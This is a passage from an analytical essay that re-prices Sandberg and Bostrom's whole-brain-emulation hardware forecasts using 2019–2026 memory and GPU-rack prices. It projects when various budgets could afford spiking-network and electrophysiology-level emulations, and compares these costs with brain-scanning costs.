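Since about 2010, memory prices have fallen more slowly than processing prices. Sandberg and Bostrom made their forecasts before that change. They gave 2019 as the year for a spiking network, so their numbers can now be compared with real prices.

### Checking the 2008 forecast

They expected a million dollars to buy 8,000 TB of working memory in 2019, or a gigabyte for 12.5 cents. Going by the figures in TechRadar, the real price that year lay somewhere between the 2018 peak of about $8 for server memory and a low for DRAM of $1.60 to $2.40. Memory therefore cost 13 to 64 times as much as they forecast. By autumn 2026 the average price was $15.20, about 120 times the 2019 forecast. (They used 2007 dollars. Correcting for inflation lowers the 2019 figures by about a fifth and the 2026 figure by a third.)

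They also expected a million dollars to buy 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019 if processing followed the supercomputer trend. Epoch AI's comparison of old and new chips implies that this much 16-bit processing cost about $400 million in 2016. With H100s at $30,000 each, it cost about $30 million in 2023. Assuming the cost fell at a steady rate between those years, it was about $130 million in 2019. The error is larger than the one for memory, but nearly all of it comes from the mismatched budget described earlier. The price formula in Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix gives $104 million for 2019, which is close to the $130 million estimate.

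| | Forecast for 2019 | Actual, 2019 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 TB of DRAM | $1 million | $13–64 million | $122 million |
| 10^18 FLOP/s at 16 bits, chips only | $1 million | about $130 million | $14 million |

The last processing figure uses the research firm Bernstein's estimate of about $55,000 per Rubin GPU, as reported in Bu (2026), *Nvidia's data centre costs soar* (in Chinese).

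Their slower commodity forecast has held up well for 32-bit arithmetic, which an emulation probably needs. Its formula implies that in mid-2026, 10^18 FLOP/s would cost about $550 million in today's money. It actually costs about $420 million on the general-purpose cores of Rubin GPUs.

### Three prices for a spiking network

GPUs need racks, networking and power supplies, so the rest of these estimates use the price of a whole rack. Morgan Stanley's figure of $7.8 million for 72 Rubin GPUs is the closest to current prices. Bernstein's $9.1 million already allows for more expensive HBM in 2027, when Bu says the racks will ship in large numbers. At the lower rack price, the Roadmap's spiking network costs:

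| What the buyer pays for | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s only | 3.5 racks | $27 million |
| FLOP/s plus separate DRAM | 3.5 racks and 8,000 TB | $149 million |
| Accelerators bought for their memory | 386 racks | $3.0 billion |

The middle figure is optimistic because it leaves out the servers that hold the DRAM. If the rest of each server costs as much as its memory, the total rises to $270 million. Without the servers, memory makes up 82% of the cost. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, so such a high share is less unusual than it would have been a few years ago.

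A buyer using accelerators could spend less than $3.0 billion by choosing Blackwell Ultra, the generation before Rubin, which has the same 288 GB of HBM per GPU. Analysts estimate that a Blackwell Ultra rack costs about $4 million (MPAK, 2026, *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra AI rack will cost about $21 million*, in Russian). At that price, 8,000 TB of HBM costs $1.5 billion. Blackwell Ultra is slower than Rubin, but this model hardly needs the extra speed.

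Using the ordinary memory in the same rack would also save money. A Rubin rack has 36 CPUs, each with 1.5 TB of DRAM, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint: third-quarter DRAM revenue nears $200 billion* (2026) (in Chinese). With that memory and the HBM combined, a rack holds about 75 TB, so 107 racks are enough. They would cost $830 million, or just under $1 billion at Bernstein's price. Nearly three-quarters of the synapses would then be in the slower CPU memory, so this only works if the program reads those synapses rarely enough.

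These prices are likely to rise before they fall. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026) reports that many Blackwell and Rubin systems shipping from early 2027 will cost over 15% more, which would raise the $3.0 billion to about $3.5 billion.

Memory is a small part of what an accelerator buyer pays for. *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 AI rack will have 340 TB of memory* (2026) (in Russian) reports Bank of America's estimate that a later rack will cost $41.6 million, of which memory accounts for about $5.3 million, or about an eighth. Nvidia has delayed that rack by a year, so both figures could change.

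The processing cost depends heavily on the kind of arithmetic. The $27 million figure is based on 16-bit peak speed on tensor cores. With 32-bit arithmetic on general-purpose cores, 10^18 FLOP/s costs about $830 million in Rubin racks, and the separate DRAM adds only 15%. Event-driven synapses reduce the requirement to about 10^17 FLOP/s. The processing then costs $83 million, which is again less than the DRAM. Accelerators bought for their memory cost $3.0 billion in all three cases.

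### Electrophysiology

At the Roadmap's level 5, by contrast, the same calculation shows memory adding less than 1% to the cost of processing. With the corrected requirement of 10^21 FLOP/s, an emulation needs 250,000 Rubin GPUs, which cost $27 billion in racks. Its 10,000 TB of DRAM would cost $152 million, or about 0.6% as much. With the Roadmap's printed total of 10^22 FLOP/s, processing costs $270 billion and memory adds 0.06%.

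A buyer of accelerators wouldn't need the separate DRAM, because the 250,000 GPUs come with 72,000 TB of HBM, seven times what the model needs. DRAM would cost as much as the processors only if its price rose to about $2,700 per gigabyte, almost 180 times the autumn 2026 price. At this level of detail, a projection that counts only FLOP/s therefore gives a good estimate of what the machine would cost today.

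### When a million or a billion dollars is enough

To turn these costs into dates, we assume that processing gets ten times cheaper every 5.8 years, the rate for AI chips from 2023 to 2025, and that memory gets ten times cheaper every 14 years, the rate in the 2010s. Budgets are in 2026 dollars, and prices start from their late 2026 levels. In the last column, the HBM in a rack gets cheaper at the memory rate and everything else at the processing rate.

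| Model and budget | FLOP/s only | Plus separate DRAM | Accelerators bought for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network, $1 million | 2035 | 2056 | 2057 |
| Spiking network, $1 billion | already | already | 2030 |
| Electrophysiology, $1 million | 2053 | 2058 | – |
| Electrophysiology, $1 billion | 2035 | 2035 | – |

Leaving out memory makes the projected date for running a spiking network on a million-dollar budget 21 years too early. By 2056, the processors would cost a few hundred dollars and the DRAM would take the rest of the budget. Accelerators cost twenty times as much today but give almost the same date, because nearly all of their price by then would be HBM. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce forecasts an HBM4 price of $24 to $44 per gigabyte in 2027. If the price rises to that level and then falls at the same slow rate, the accelerator date moves to about 2060 or later.

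These dates are based on a slow decline from the 2026 price, which is probably too pessimistic. If the shortage ends and DRAM prices return to the path they were on in 2025, when Samsung's average was about $2.90 per gigabyte, the date with DRAM priced separately moves from 2056 to about 2045. Prices might not fall all the way back, though. TechInsights reports that the industry increasingly expects its long-term profit margins to settle above those of earlier cycles. A return to the old rate of progress, with memory getting ten times cheaper every 4.8 years, would matter even more than the end of the shortage. A million dollars would then be enough in 2038, even starting from the current price.

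Slower progress in processing narrows the gap by delaying the date from FLOP/s alone. With a tenfold time of 8.2 years, that date is 2043 for event-driven synapses with 32-bit arithmetic, and 2051 if the program needs the full 10^18 FLOP/s at 32 bits. The date with DRAM included moves by at most a year, from 2056 to 2057.

The budget matters much more than it did in the Roadmap. For a billion-dollar project, the Roadmap advised subtracting 14.4 years from the memory dates, the time it takes for three tenfold drops in price at 4.8 years each. If each drop takes 14 years, the same budget moves the dates 42 years earlier. Whether memory delays an emulation of this type therefore depends mostly on the project's budget.

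For an electrophysiology-level emulation on a million-dollar budget, memory is under 1% of the cost today, but it eventually determines when the emulation becomes affordable, because processing gets cheaper much faster. If processing takes 8.2 years to get ten times cheaper, however, it is still the larger cost, and including memory only moves the date from 2063 to 2065. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrophysiology is detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. The updated prices still roughly support that for a billion-dollar project, since the processing becomes affordable around 2051 even with 32-bit arithmetic and the slower trend.

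### Fewer synapses and smaller synapses

The Roadmap's 8,000 TB comes from a high synapse count and a compact way of storing each synapse. Changing either one moves the date a long way. The table gives the cost of the DRAM alone at $15.20 per gigabyte, and the year when a million dollars buys it at the 14-year rate:

| Bytes per synapse | 10^14 synapses | Year | 10^15 synapses | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
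| 3 (compressed snapshot) | $4.6 million | 2036 | $46 million | 2050 |
| 8 (the Roadmap) | $12 million | 2042 | $122 million | 2056 |
| 32 (allowing for learning) | $49 million | 2051 | $486 million | 2065 |
| 53 (NEST in 2018) | $81 million | 2054 | $806 million | 2068 |

In every row, a billion dollars is enough to buy the DRAM today. The dates when a million dollars will be enough span 32 years. The low end isn't very realistic, because three bytes leave no room to store anything that changes while the emulation runs.

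Sandberg and Bostrom could tolerate rough counts because a tenfold error moved a date by only about five years. A tenfold error in the memory requirement now moves the date by 14 years. Reliable figures for the number of synapses in a human brain and the number of variables each synapse needs would therefore improve this projection more than they would have in 2008.

The memory for emulating smaller brains is already affordable on a small budget. The Roadmap puts a mouse's synapse count at 0.1% of a human's, a rat's at 0.26%, a cat's at 3% and a macaque's at 14%. If the human requirement of 8,000 TB is scaled by these percentages, the DRAM would cost about $120,000 for a mouse, $320,000 for a rat, $3.6 million for a cat and $17 million for a macaque.

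### Slowing the emulation down

A project that can't afford a real-time emulation might settle for a slow one. Sandberg says in a footnote to his 2014 model that a slower emulation needs proportionally less computing power, so a project willing to accept one could succeed earlier. He didn't include this in the model. It is true of processing, but with memory counted the cost is

cost = (speed × cost of real-time processing) + cost of memory

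where a speed of 1 is real time. Slowing down reduces only the first term, which is why Hanson expected the slowest emulations to run at about the speed where the two costs are equal.

For a spiking network at today's prices, that speed is about 4.5 times faster than real time, because real-time processing costs $27 million and the DRAM costs $122 million. Running the network ten times slower than real time would cut the total from $149 million to $124 million. On a million-dollar budget, this would bring the date forward by less than a year. Slowing down wouldn't help a buyer of accelerators, who needs all 386 racks to hold the model at any speed.

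For electrophysiology the footnote is right, at least for a large project. A billion dollars today would buy 10,000 TB of DRAM and enough processing to run the model at about a thirtieth of real time, nine years before the same money would buy full speed. For a million-dollar project, the footnote is wrong again. If only FLOP/s are counted, a million dollars would buy an emulation running at a thousandth of real time in 2035. But the memory for it would still cost about $38 million that year and wouldn't fall to a million dollars until 2057.

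Hanson's middle estimate was far slower, at a ten-billionth of human speed, because he priced the memory as disk storage. Grace calculates that an emulation running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. With DRAM, memory and processing costs for electrophysiology are equal at about 1/180 of real time. That speed will rise if processing prices keep falling faster than memory prices. On the trends used here, it would reach real time around 2049, after which running even a detailed emulation slowly would save little. With the slower processing trend, it would reach real time around 2071.

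An emulation that runs slowly enough to use flash can cut the cost of 8,000 TB of memory from $122 million to about $15 million. Flash wears out as it is rewritten, so this saving is only available to an emulation that learns little or saves its changes rarely.

### Scanning costs and the price of another copy

This hardware is useless without a model to run on it. Schons argues that the central problem is getting the data to set the model's parameters, not storing or computing them. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of the roundworm and the fruit fly, but nobody has recorded every neuron in any adult animal's brain. The best recordings of the roundworm cover about half of its 300 neurons for a few minutes.

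Schons estimates that mapping the wiring of a first human brain would cost about $100 billion, and later ones tens of billions each. The estimate is a simple extrapolation from the mouse, scaled up a thousandfold, and it assumes that computers take over nearly all the checking of traced neurons. For a human map to cost $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about a cent. In mice, the checking alone now costs about $1,000 per neuron.

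The hardware for a spiking network is a minor expense compared with a $100 billion scan. Separate DRAM and processors would add about 0.15%, and even 386 racks of accelerators would add only 3%. Schons's optimistic estimate puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s, with a possible delay of 20 to 50 years. By the late 2040s, a billion dollars would long since have been enough to buy the hardware for a spiking network, and on the 5.8-year trend it would also be enough to buy the processing for electrophysiology. The objection is therefore mostly right about the first emulation, since memory prices are unlikely to determine its date unless the hardware budget is tiny compared with the scanning budget.

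Hardware matters more once researchers have a working model of one brain. They can copy the file cheaply, but each running copy needs its own processors and can share only part of its memory with other copies. At today's prices, about 670 copies of a spiking network on separate DRAM would cost as much as the $100 billion scan. On Rubin racks, 33 copies would cost that much. Emulating a second person would also require paying for another scan.

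On the trends above, the processing for one more copy would cost about $6,000 by 2048, and the DRAM would cost between $0.6 million and $3.8 million. The lower figure assumes that DRAM prices return to their 2025 path. Copies that share their wiring would need somewhat less DRAM. If the emulation needs the full 10^18 FLOP/s at 32 bits, the processing would cost about $0.2 million. With the slower tenfold time of 8.2 years, it would cost about $2 million, which is similar to the cost of the DRAM.

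The same reasoning limits what Sandberg's model calls overshoot, the number of emulations that a million dollars can run when the first one arrives. If scanning or neuroscience takes longest, computers keep improving in the meantime, and in a quarter of those scenarios the number reaches several billion. Sandberg assumes that emulations could compete with human workers at roughly a million dollars each, so a large overshoot would mean a sudden economic change. But running a billion emulations for a million dollars leaves a tenth of a cent for each one's memory. From the 2025 price, 8,000 TB would take about 145 years to fall to that price at the 14-year rate, and even the 50 TB for a level 3 model would take over a century. In 2064, the median arrival date in his model, a million dollars would buy the DRAM for between 4 and 24 spiking networks.

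These costs can also be converted to hourly rates for comparison with human labour. Bu describes Bernstein spreading the cost of a data centre's equipment over six years. On that basis, hardware for a spiking network costs about $500 an hour for processing alone, $2,800 with separate DRAM and $57,000 with accelerators bought for their memory, before electricity. AI Impacts forecast in 2015 that the hardware for this level of detail would cost $100 an hour by 2027, counting only processing. The processing cost is about five times that forecast, and the other two are 28 times and more than 500 times the forecast.
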